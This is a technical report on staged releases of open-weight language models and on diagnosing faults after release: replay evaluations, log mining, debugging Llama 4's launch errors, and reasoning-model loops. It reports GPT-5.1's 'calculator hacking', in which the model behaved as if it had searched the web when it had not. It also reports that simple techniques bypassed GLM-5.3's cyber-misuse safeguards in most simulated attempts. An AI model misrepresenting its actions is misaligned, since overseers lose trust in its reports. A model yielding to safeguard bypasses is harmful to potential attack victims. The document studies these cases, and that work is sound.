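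Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to its own customers on August 14 but held back the weights. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the company promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Z.ai held them back because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that this skill had developed faster than it expected as it scaled up the later stages of training.

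Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

The traffic in those two weeks probably resembled later use more closely than traffic from a free trial would, because customers paid for subscriptions or by the token and Z.ai marketed the model for coding. Z.ai's endpoint was probably still the only one, so every request passed through the company's own machines, which was no longer true once the weights came out. Z.ai also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, where they could deliberately test for misuse.

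A period of endpoint-only access can't reveal faults in third-party software. The request to make GLM-5.3's chat template work in llama.cpp came in November, a little over two months after the release. Nobody could have run into that problem on Z.ai's endpoint.

Sources disagree about when the weights appeared. Noze gave August 25, three days ahead of schedule, which matches the repository's creation date. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai announced the release on the evening of August 28. Both dates could be right, since a developer can create a repository privately and open it later.

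The effect of the safety evaluation is harder to determine, because the model card gives neither the results of the evaluation nor any change that followed from it. Z.ai's Li Zixuan said that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive testing before it published the weights. A new condition in the licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to the model, but this does not repair the model itself.

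Z.ai had told Reuters that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 has no screening or monitoring unless they build their own, so a test of the whole service can make the downloaded model look safer than it is. On the day of the launch, Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

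Outside tests don't show whether the delay helped. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8 and reported that the older model's safeguards allowed it to help develop working attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result makes it hard to believe that two weeks were enough to solve the problem. It doesn't show whether the published weights were better than the version customers had used on August 14. Complaints that GLM-5.3 refuses more than GLM-5.2 don't show this either, because they compare it with the previous model.

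Z.ai could answer the question by running the same requests through the checkpoints from before and after the evaluation and publishing both sets of results. For a rougher comparison, a customer who saved prompts and answers from mid-August could send the same prompts to the published weights, several times each because sampling is random. A large difference would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights or the filters around them.

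### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral AI opened an API preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them on October 29, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters, and every example in its model card uses eight graphics processors, so few private users could run it at home. Private users will probably continue to use it mainly through the API, so an API preview is more informative than it would be for a small model that people run on laptops.

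Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real cyberattacks easier and said it had adapted its safeguards accordingly. It reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. News.at attributes the change to the model's abilities, not to anything users did during the preview. Without a refusal rate from October 6 for comparison, the figure can't show whether those 23 days made a difference.

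The published files also include a compressed version for NVIDIA's newest chips. Good results from the endpoint may not apply to this version unless Mistral served it during the preview.

Mistral's licence may help with faults that the preview missed. Anyone who offers the model as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral, so the company should know which businesses run its model for others and whom to contact about a fault. Z.ai's condition applies only to the very largest hosts. People who run Mistral's model for themselves don't need a commercial licence.

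### Replaying old conversations

A developer with an archive of conversations can test a new model on real prompts without exposing anyone to it. OpenAI described one such method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. Researchers take past conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off just before one of the older model's answers. The new model then writes its own answer, and another model checks it for unwanted behaviour.

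OpenAI's researchers used the method to study GPT-5.1 and found a habit they called calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. They traced this to a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of the browser. Few testers would have thought to test for this. GPT-5.1 is a closed model, but the method works the same way on open-weight models.

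Replay also makes it easy to compare checkpoints. A developer can run the same 100,000 conversations through last week's checkpoint and today's, and any large difference comes from the model, because the users and prompts are the same. With a public endpoint, an apparent improvement may only mean that different people used the model that week.

However, the new model answers at only one point in a conversation that an older model helped write. If the new model tends to make a small mistake early and build on it for thirty turns, a replay that starts at turn 30 will miss this, because the older model wrote the earlier answers. The users were also replying to the older model, so the replay leaves out any objections they would have made to the new model's answer.

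Tools cause more trouble. If the agent opened config.json in the original conversation but the new model asks to search the whole folder, the archive has no result to return. The developer can rebuild the user's folder (if it has the contents, which it seldom does), let another model invent a plausible result, or stop there and judge only the request. This problem comes up almost immediately in coding sessions.

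The archive of past conversations limits what a developer of open-weight models can learn. OpenAI serves its own models and can draw on a very large number of conversations. Z.ai has only those from its own services. A newcomer may have almost none and have to rely on older public collections such as WildChat.

A free preview can fill part of this gap. If the terms allow it, a company like Arcee can keep the preview's conversations and run them through each later checkpoint, even if the later model reasons and the preview did not. The company would learn how the new model handles real requests from those users, but it could not use the replay to test prompts longer than the preview's endpoint accepted.

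## The first weeks: from complaints and logs to a diagnosed fault

Once the weights are public, the developer hears about failures from many places, and most of the reports are incomplete. Logs contain the exact prompt and settings but usually don't show that the answer was wrong. People who report wrong answers on forums may not know which template or precision the host used. To fix the fault, an engineer has to combine enough information from both sources to reproduce it.

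### The signals and their biases

| Signal | What it is good for | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint logs | Exact inputs, settings and software versions | They cover one operator's customers, and only those who allow storage |
| Error and retry rates | Outages, timeouts, malformed tool calls | A wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success |
| User ratings | Answers that people dislike | Few people rate answers, and they may reward length or a friendly tone |
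| Issue trackers | Crashes, often with the error message | Most of the people who post are technical users running the model themselves |
| Model-page discussions | Mistakes in the published files | Customers of a host seldom look there |
| Forums and social media | Early warning of strange behaviour | Striking examples spread even if they are rare, usually without settings |
| Reports from hosts | Problems that affect many customers | A host may not know about its own mistakes, or may not want to admit them |

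Error rates also depend on what counts as one event. Suppose 5% of a model's tool calls are malformed and the harness tries each call up to three times. If the attempts are independent, all three fail only once in 8,000 calls (0.05³), so users notice almost nothing even though one attempt in 20 logs an error. One customer's broken program that retries all night can also log more errors than all the other customers combined. It helps to count failed attempts, failed tasks and affected users separately.

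Some visitors to model pages read the configuration files. After Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the user fmello93 pointed out in *Wrong scale factor?* that a number in the file was 8 and should be 32. Someone replied that they had confirmed this internally. Another user wrote that the model's long stories turned into gibberish and wondered if the error was related. It may well have been, because the number affects how the model represents token positions. *Update config.json*, by Sanyam, records that Meta corrected the number for one of the models by changing a single line.

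Developers of inference engines can notice missing information in a model's files before it causes bad output. In *Can we add `use_scaled_rope` in the config.json?*, one developer asked Meta to add a setting to Llama 3.1's configuration file, because software like vLLM could not determine from the file whether to apply a new calculation.

Reports can also be wrong about what happened. In *MoE quantization*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user who couldn't load a compressed version of Llama 4 Scout wrote that it had worked until a driver update forced a new installation. The user later edited the post to say it had never worked. An engineer who believed the original post would have wasted time looking for what the update had broken.

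### What people report when they run a model themselves

In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reports from people who run or fine-tune open-weight models. They collected all 5,302 issues from the official GitHub repositories of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, up to April 23, 2025, and narrowed them to 2,176 by searching for words such as "error", "crash" and "unexpected". Two researchers read these and removed feature requests, general questions, duplicates and anything they couldn't confirm as a failure. That left 705 failures, with 449 involving Qwen, 170 Llama and 86 DeepSeek.

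Two people from a team of six independently labelled each failure's symptom, its cause, and whether it arose during fine-tuning or ordinary use. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Cause | Crashes | Wrong or unusable output | Hangs and slow runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment (libraries, drivers, hardware) | 227 | 69 | 24 | 320 |
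| User configuration and usage | 104 | 70 | 7 | 181 |
| Data and input, including quantization | 46 | 37 | 0 | 83 |
| Software defects, including the tokenizer | 35 | 63 | 3 | 101 |
| Unknown | 19 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 431 | 239 | 35 | 705 |

Crashes made up 61.1% of the reports. Yu and colleagues put environment faults at 45.7% and user configuration at 25.4%, but the counts in their table give 45.4% and 25.7%. The most common cause was an incompatible software library, with 151 cases. Among the wrong outputs, 94 were meaningless text and 46 were repetitive text.

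These are shares of reports, and people are much more likely to report a crash than a wrong answer. Suppose wrong answers were 100 times as common as crashes, but users reported one crash in 10 and one wrong answer in 2,000. Two-thirds of the reports would still be about crashes. The keyword search probably increased the imbalance, since someone who writes "the model repeats itself" may not use any of the search terms.

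Yu and colleagues conclude that flaws in the models themselves are not users' main difficulty. This conclusion is hard to avoid, because none of the categories they describe covers faults learned in training. They also assigned a cause to all 239 cases of wrong output but left 19 crashes unexplained, which is odd because a crash, unlike a wrong answer, usually comes with an error message. Some of the faults they attributed to settings or libraries may have been in the weights.

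An endpoint's log would contain a very different mix. The host's engineers choose the libraries and drivers once, so a customer can't install the wrong version. A model that crashes while loading on somebody's computer never receives a prompt, so the developer's log has no trace of it. But the log includes many wrong answers that nobody complained about. It also includes successful requests, which an issue tracker lacks, so only the log can give a failure rate.

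The mix of reported problems changes as software improves. Wrong output accounted for 20.8% of the reports about the original Qwen and 40.1% of those about Qwen2.5. Yu and colleagues think the share rose because users had fewer problems getting the newer model to run.

### Searching a log for failures that nobody has named

Suppose a developer has stored a million conversations, and 1,000 of them contain a failure that nobody knows about. An engineer who reads 300 at random has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. It makes sense to draw part of the sample from groups where failures are more likely, such as conversations with very long prompts, rare languages, answers that reached the length limit, or requests for another attempt. To estimate the overall failure rate from such a sample, the engineer has to weight each group by its share of the traffic.

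Another language model can grade all one million conversations, checking whether each answer addressed the request, used the right language and ended properly. Its prompt also needs an open question to find unknown failures, such as whether anything else about the answer was strange.

A grader like this makes many false alarms. If p is the failure rate, s the share of failures it catches and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags, then

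share of flags that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers would flag 900 real failures here and 9,990 good answers. Only 8% of its flags would be real. The developer can correct for this when estimating the failure rate. If q is the share of all conversations that the grader flags, then

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

But the correction is very sensitive to f. If the grader flags 1.05% of good answers and the developer assumes 1%, the estimate will be too high, and for rare failures the error can be larger than the true rate. So a grader is more useful for finding examples of a rare failure than for measuring how often it happens.

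That leaves 10,890 flagged conversations, too many to read. To group them, engineers can first use an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering method such as k-means then places k centres among these lists, assigns each text to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its texts. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

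It's better to have the grader write a sentence about what went wrong in each conversation, and embed that sentence, than to embed the whole conversation. Whole conversations group by topic, so a fault that makes the model loop may end up split among recipes, Python and poetry. Embedding the grader's sentences also tends to put false alarms in groups of their own. If a grader dislikes short answers, for instance, a reviewer can see this from a few examples and dismiss the whole group.

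With 100 groups, reading ten conversations from each means reading only 1,000. A fault with five examples will probably be lost inside a larger group, so reviewers should also read the conversations furthest from any group's centre. They should read some that the grader passed as well, which can reveal a common failure that the grader doesn't detect.

Once reviewers have found a group of real failures, they can compare it with the rest of the traffic. If one engine version handled 2% of all conversations but 80% of those in the group, its failure rate is 40 times the average, and engineers can start by investigating that version.

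### When the text is missing

All of this requires stored text. Under a zero-retention contract, a host can run automatic checks while it processes a request and keep the totals, but it can't search past conversations for a newly discovered fault or rerun the prompt that failed. As with a free preview, the stored conversations include little confidential work, so a fault that occurs mainly with medical records or contracts may hardly appear in the log.

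Privacy rules affect what text remains in the logs. Under EU data-protection law, companies need a legal basis to process personal data and may not keep it in identifiable form longer than necessary. A developer that removes names and account numbers may also remove whatever triggered the failure. For example, a model that gets stuck in a loop on an unusual surname may work normally when the name is replaced with "[PERSON]", because the tokens are different.

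A host that deletes all prompts and answers can still record the checkpoint, the template and engine versions, the sampling settings, the token counts and the reason each answer stopped. These records can show that a fault began with a software update, but not which prompts trigger it.

### From a symptom to its cause

With a failing prompt in hand, engineers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

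1. Capture the input as token numbers, together with the sampling settings, the software versions, the random seed if there is one, and the raw output before any parser changes it. Run the same request again on the same system. If the raw output is correct and the user saw something broken, the fault is in the parser or the harness. If the failure never returns, something is missing from the record, or the cause may be load.

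2. Send the same tokens and settings to the reference implementation, with the highest-precision weights available. If the failure disappears, the cause is probably in the host's engine, precision, hardware or load. If it continues at a similar rate, the remaining suspects are the weights, the settings and the input itself. The reference implementation can also be wrong.

3. Change the template. Convert the original conversation with the developer's current template and compare the tokens with those from step 1. If they are identical, a host's altered template isn't the cause, and no model runs are necessary to show this. If they differ and the new tokens stop the failure, the original template is at fault. The developer's own template may contain the mistake, so engineers should also check it against the format used in training.

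4. Change the engine, then the precision, then the host, and keep everything else the same. If the failure disappears with 16-bit weights, for example, it depends on quantization. It may depend on something else as well. A fault that needs both an 8-bit cache and a particular chip will disappear when either one changes, so engineers have to try the combinations before they decide what to repair.

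5. Add load by sending the same request alongside many others. A failure that appears only now comes from how the system shares its memory and computation between requests.

If the correct input still fails at sensible settings on several independent implementations, at full precision and without load, the weights are the likely cause. There is a good case for retraining only when these checks point to the weights.

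Engineers can speed up steps 2 and 4 by comparing probabilities instead of answers. They pass the same tokens through both systems and compare the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ that each gives to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

is zero if they agree exactly. For a version of Google's Gemma 3, Unsloth (2025), a company that publishes compressed models, measured about 0.02 for a 4-bit copy and 0.97 for its smallest one. A surprisingly large value reveals a difference even if neither system has produced a bad answer yet. Engineers can then compare the intermediate results layer by layer to find where the difference begins.

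Benchmark scores are a rougher check, and the benchmark software may be faulty. Llama 3.1 8B should score about 68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but Unsloth found that an incorrect implementation of the test can give 35%. The tokenizer caused a small error because it has different tokens for "A" with and without a space in front. Counting both raised the score from 67.8% to 68.2%.

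Because sampling is random, each comparison needs enough runs. Suppose a failure occurred once in 50 runs and an engineer then changes the template. If the true failure rate was 2% and the change did nothing, the chance of 50 clean runs is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. By the rule of three, the engineer needs about 150 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Even 150 may be too few, because one failure in 50 runs gives a poor estimate of the true rate. If that rate was 0.5%, an unchanged system would pass 150 runs in a row 47% of the time. It's usually worth looking first for a prompt that fails more often. At a failure rate of 20%, 14 clean runs are enough.

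Yu and colleagues' results suggest where to look first. Incompatible libraries were the most common cause of crashes, at 34.6%. Libraries caused 28% of wrong-output cases, incorrect settings caused 26%, and the tokenizer and the handling of special markers caused 17%. The tokenizer and special markers caused hardly any crashes, so they deserve much more attention when a model runs without crashing but its output is wrong.

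### Llama 4, April 2025

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick about 400 billion. The Information had reported the day before that Meta had delayed the launch, according to Fidelity's *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*.

The Llama 4 models needed new code in every engine. They process images and text together, and some of their layers use no position encoding. Another new feature adjusts attention in very long texts, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes this design as key to how Scout handles them. Red Hat's *Llama 4 herd is here with Day 0 inference support in vLLM* (2025) announced support on launch day, before engineers could learn from public use.

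In its launch post, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That was not the version people could download.

Meta was already correcting its own software. Bharambe and Shah (2025) recorded the changes to Llama Stack, which is Meta's toolkit for running the models and includes a reference implementation. They added Llama 4 shortly before noon on April 5 and removed two markers for Python code seven hours later. On April 6, they changed the marker that ends a tool message and rewrote part of the system prompt so that tool calls would work over several turns.

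The developer Simon Willison tried Scout through OpenRouter on a script that summarises online discussions. The model repeated "The reason)" until it ran out of tokens. Willison wrote in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) that he might have reached a broken instance. He later got a usable but short summary from Groq, another host. His suspicion is understandable, but he reported only one run on each host, so chance could also explain the difference.

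On April 7, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, responded to reports of mixed quality across services. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that public implementations would need several days to stabilize, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test sets.

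If he was right that poor implementations were the cause, scores should rise as engineers fix them. By the end of that day, independent testers had published scores that could serve as a baseline. Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) reported an average of 67.0% for Maverick and 61.5% for Scout. Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points and Scout 36 on its index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

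On April 8, LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced new rules. The Decoder reported that the model's answers in the comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the model fell from second place to fifth. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, but Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that nothing warned readers that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

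On April 9, Meta corrected an error in its reference implementation. Like many language models, Scout uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating parts of the model's internal representation, some quickly and some slowly. For long texts, the slowest rotations have to slow down further. llama-stack-mirror's *Mirror llama4 rope scaling fixes, small model simplify* shows that Meta's code had slowed them by a factor of 8 when Scout needed 16. As a result, those parts of the representation encoded tokens as twice as far apart as they should have been.

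According to a comment in the new code, the values should have come from the model's parameter file, but Meta wrote them into the program because "we have shipped the models everywhere". Al-Dahle had blamed public implementations, but Meta's own reference was faulty until April 9, so comparing a host with it before then would have been unreliable.

vLLM had a separate error. Attention works in parallel parts called heads, each of which compares a query from one token with keys from others. Scout first scales each query and key to a standard size:

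norm(x) = x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Each attention head should scale its query and key by its own root-mean-square value, but vLLM calculated one value across all heads. For example, if two heads have root-mean-square values of 1 and 3, scaling them separately brings both to 1, but scaling them together brings them to about 0.45 and 1.34. If this happens to both the query and the key, the first head's attention scores are only 0.2 times their proper size, and the second head's are 1.8 times. The model still writes fluent text, so a user would see only somewhat worse answers.

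Unsloth reported on April 24 that Meta and vLLM had fixed this, and that the llama.cpp and Transformers libraries had used the wrong value for ε. It also cited a test in which its compressed files, run locally, scored much higher than several hosted versions. Unsloth distributes those files, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the engine errors make the result plausible.

| Score | Model | Before | After | What changed |
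|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reported by Unsloth | Not named | 68.58% | 71.53% | vLLM's scaling of queries and keys |
| Digits' own benchmark | Scout | 46.4% | 51.9% | A newer vLLM with several fixes |
| Artificial Analysis index | Scout | 36 | 43 | Grading |
| Artificial Analysis index | Maverick | 49 | 50 | Grading |

Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them on April 9, Scout gained seven points with no change to the model or the engine. Anyone who saw the score that week could easily have attributed the rise to the bug fixes.

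The gain on MMLU-Pro was probably measured on Scout. vLLM's developers had measured between 80.2% and 80.4% for Maverick on three types of chip, close to the 80.5% that Meta reported, so 68.58% would be strangely low for that model. Their Maverick tests couldn't have revealed the RoPE error, because only Scout uses the scaled rotations.

The accounting-software company Digits found in *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* that Scout's accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points, enough to overtake the older Llama 3.3 70B. Scout's average response time fell from 4.89 to 1.98 seconds, but its rate of invented information rose slightly, from 0.46% to 0.58%. Digits changed many parts of vLLM at once, so its results don't show how much any one fix contributed.

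Al-Dahle was therefore right that implementation errors had made Scout look worse than it was. The fixes did not address the complaint about LMArena, where people had voted on a different model from the one released. The released Maverick ranked 32nd there on April 12, though the differences between neighbouring models were small. The fixes also could not settle the accusation about test sets, because correcting an engine can raise a model's scores whether or not the model was trained on the questions.

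Some users complained that they couldn't use Scout's advertised limit of 10 million tokens. According to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph*, Groq and Fireworks had limited prompts to 128,000 tokens and Together.ai to 328,000. Each host would have to raise its own limit.

The models' coding ability also remained in doubt. In its guide *Llama 4*, Unsloth reported that the full-precision model failed two small programming tests, including a copy of the game Flappy Bird. It failed on many hosts and with ordinary Hugging Face software, which suggests that the fault was in the weights. Asking the model to find and fix the bugs in its code solved most of the problems. However, the guide doesn't give the engine versions, so some of those runs may have used versions with the errors that engineers later fixed.

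The complaint about long texts is harder to judge. On Fiction.live's test of story comprehension, with 120,000 tokens of text, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. The Decoder published these results on April 7, two days before Meta corrected the RoPE factor. The wrong factor can't explain Maverick's score, because Maverick doesn't use the scaled rotations. It could have lowered Scout's score, and running the same stories through Scout with factors of 8 and 16 would test this.

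## Loops, garbled text and stray characters

Scout's endless repetition of "The reason)" was a case of output collapse, in which the text stops being a usable answer. A model may also string unrelated words together or put a Chinese character in English code. Faults in a host's software can garble text, as memory errors did in GLM-5's serving system. But collapse can also come from the weights or from the way an engine picks each token, and in those cases switching hosts may not help.

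### How repetition feeds itself

Real text contains choruses, tables and lists, so in training a language model learns that a phrase that has just occurred twice will often occur a third time. Because the model's own output becomes part of its input, a loop can then develop in a few steps:

1. The model writes a sentence, perhaps for lack of a better idea.
2. When it next has to start a sentence, the first word of the old one is a little more likely than before, because it is already in the context.
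3. If the engine picks that word, the second word of the old sentence becomes more likely, then the third, until the model has copied all of it.
4. The context now contains two copies, which makes a third more likely still.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), researchers repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's prompt. The probability that the model would continue "Answer is" with "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies of a sentence made every model they tested, large or small, much more likely to produce that sentence again.

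*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) sorted sentences into five groups by how likely a model initially rated them, and found that the most likely sentences gained most from repetition. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it tends to produce the sentences that repeat most easily. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) also found that the effect of repetition was strong with greedy decoding and weaker with random sampling.

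Suppose a model has a 2% chance of leaving a loop in each cycle. After 50 cycles, about 36% of loops (0.98⁵⁰) are still running. This estimate is too low, because each new copy makes the next one more likely. If the chance of escape starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth with every cycle, the chances over all cycles add up to 0.02/0.1 = 20%, and about 82% of loops never end.

Temperature strongly affects these odds. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, the engine continues a 20-token loop with probability 0.99 at each token and picks the one alternative with probability 0.01. The chance that the loop lasts 50 cycles is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. At 0.5, the alternative's probability falls to about 0.0001 and the loop lasts 50 cycles 90% of the time, while at zero the loop never ends.

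Top-p sampling can undo the benefit of a high temperature. With a top-p of 0.95, the value in GLM-5's settings file, a token with a probability of 0.99 reaches the threshold alone, so the engine discards every alternative. If every token in a loop is this likely, the model can't break out of it, even at a temperature of 1.0.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied what happens inside a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model when it loops. When the loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped towards zero, and its internal activations for the same word became almost identical from one cycle to the next. The model's attention went mostly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, so once the recent text consisted of copies, very little else influenced the next token.

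### Why some reasoning models never finish thinking

Loops became rarer in ordinary chat models as training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics contest. They generated 20 answers to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, and counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

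Every model looped at low temperatures. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model, the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) looped in 76% of its answers and the largest (32 billion) in 37%. Most models looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest third.

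OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that supplied its training answers, looped in 4%. If the smaller model had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more often than QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

They propose two ways in which such errors produce loops. The first starts with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7 and goes back to recheck something with probability 0.3. The student learns how to go back, but can't tell which of five possible steps forward is the right one. Training rewards it for spreading the 0.7 over all five, which leaves 0.14 for each. In general, if going back has probability p and the student confuses n forward steps, each of them gets

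(1 − p)/n

and greedy decoding goes back whenever this is less than p. The model then returns to the same point and makes the same choice again. Pipis and colleagues trained small networks to find paths through a star-shaped graph with five branches, using these same odds, and saw the loops they expected at low temperatures.

The second way can happen without a hard step. When several steps are equally good, small errors bias the model towards one of them, and the bias is similar each time the model reaches a similar point. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake several times.

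Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that a graph is much simpler than a proof. They checked only one real loop, from a problem about pairs of letters. They cut the student's text just before the final loop and let the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it, also with greedy decoding. The teacher made good progress and didn't get stuck, so the text itself didn't make looping inevitable.

Duan and colleagues collected tasks that provoke loops, such as long division, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, into a test of 700 items called LoopBench. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of whole statements, and wrote that they saw no significant link between looping and model size. That seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but their own results for two model families suggest that the answer depends on the kind of loop:

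| Share of answers that loop on LoopBench | 7–8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen models, statements | 44.9% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen models, digits | 17.1% | 19.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3, statements | 10.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3, digits | 18.9% | 22.0% | 26.4% |

Larger models in both families had fewer statement loops, but not fewer digit loops. Training for reasoning seems to add mainly statement loops. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had them in 10.4% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for its base model, while digit loops were about equally common in both. Closed models also looped, but less often. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5 to 7% of LoopBench, almost always in digits.

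Loops and wrong answers often occur together. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports the share of failed 2025 AIME answers in which the model kept returning to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. For DeepSeek's smallest Qwen model, this was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with random sampling. A hard problem could cause both the loop and the failure, so these figures don't show how many answers the model would have got right without looping.

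A model can start looping before it repeats itself word for word. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences in each looping answer into 200 groups by the model's internal activations. The model began to cycle through the same few groups while its wording still varied. At this stage, words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually common and drew more of the model's attention than usual.

"Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" may get more blame for loops than they deserve. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 paper from the American developer Liquid AI, lists the tokens that most often began a loop in one of the company's own models. "The" came first with 11.4%, while those three words together accounted for about 8%. "The" may rank first because it is common in any English text.

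### Detecting collapse automatically

An exact loop is easy for a program to recognise. A common measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens:

repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams)

If a model writes a sentence of ten different words 20 times, only ten of the text's 197 four-word runs are different, so the measure is 95%. *Learning to Break the Loop* reports 1.1% for human-written encyclopaedia text. A threshold between the two easily separates these cases, but tables, licence texts and lists of similar function calls also score high and may be what the user wanted.

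The measure can miss a loop at the end of a long answer. If a model writes 20,000 good tokens and then repeats itself for 1,000, the loop hardly raises the average, so it's better to check the last few hundred tokens separately. Another solution is to look for one heavily repeated passage anywhere in the text, as Pipis and colleagues' rule of 30 tokens and 20 appearances does. Liquid AI's more sensitive rule requires a passage to repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters. Both rules would wrongly flag a correct answer to a request for 300 decimal places of 1/7, because it repeats the digits 142857 fifty times.

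Compression can also reveal repetition, and it doesn't require choosing a passage length in advance. Programs such as gzip replace repeated text with short references to an earlier copy. Ordinary English prose shrinks to between a third and a half of its size, while a 100-character sentence repeated 100 times shrinks to less than 2% of its size. But logs, web pages and structured data also compress very well, so a host needs a different threshold for each kind of output.

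Neither method works for text that is nonsense but not repetitive. *Deepseek v4 flash generating gibberish*, a post by a user of the app-building service MindStudio, shows DeepSeek V4 Flash producing a long run of loosely related words such as "destiny fate chance luck fortune". Few phrases occur twice, so a repetition detector would miss it. Another language model would assign the text a very low probability, which a host could use as a test, but the host would have to pay to run a second model on every answer.

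The easiest signal to collect is the engine's record that an answer stopped at the length limit. It also helps show how much of the output comes from loops. If a normal answer has 2,000 tokens and 1% of answers loop until they reach 163,840 tokens, the limit in one of Z.ai's tests, the looping answers produce 45% of all output. On a host with a much lower limit, though, many answers that reach it will be correct work cut short. Some models also write at great length without looping, as OpenThinker3 did at high temperatures.

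Agents need other rules, because an agent can write a normal message each time and still make no progress. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flagged an agent when it called the same tool with the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns. One model did this in 12.4% of its runs. The paper also flagged pairs of consecutive reasoning steps that shared more than 75% of their distinct words. The first rule would also flag an agent that has a good reason to repeat a call, such as checking every minute whether a long build has finished.

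One agent they flagged kept calling a tool for ending the task because, it said, the system wasn't responding to tool calls. If that was true, the harness was at least part of the cause.

A program can find stray characters by checking which script each character belongs to, using its Unicode number. This makes a Chinese character in a Python file easy to spot, but the character might belong there, in a comment or a translated message. A better rule is to flag only scripts that don't appear anywhere in the prompt. This rule misses real faults when a harness fills the prompt with files in several languages. It also misses any stray word in the expected script, which was part of the problem with DeepSeek V3.1.

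### The "extreme" character in DeepSeek V3.1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.1 on August 21, 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes inserted the character "极", which means "extreme", into code. According to IT Services Circle's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token*, users first saw the problem on two hosts, Volcano Engine and Chutes, then in Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy and on DeepSeek's own service. On the model's Hugging Face page, users opened one thread to ask whether others had noticed it and another to report garbled output in complicated tool calls.

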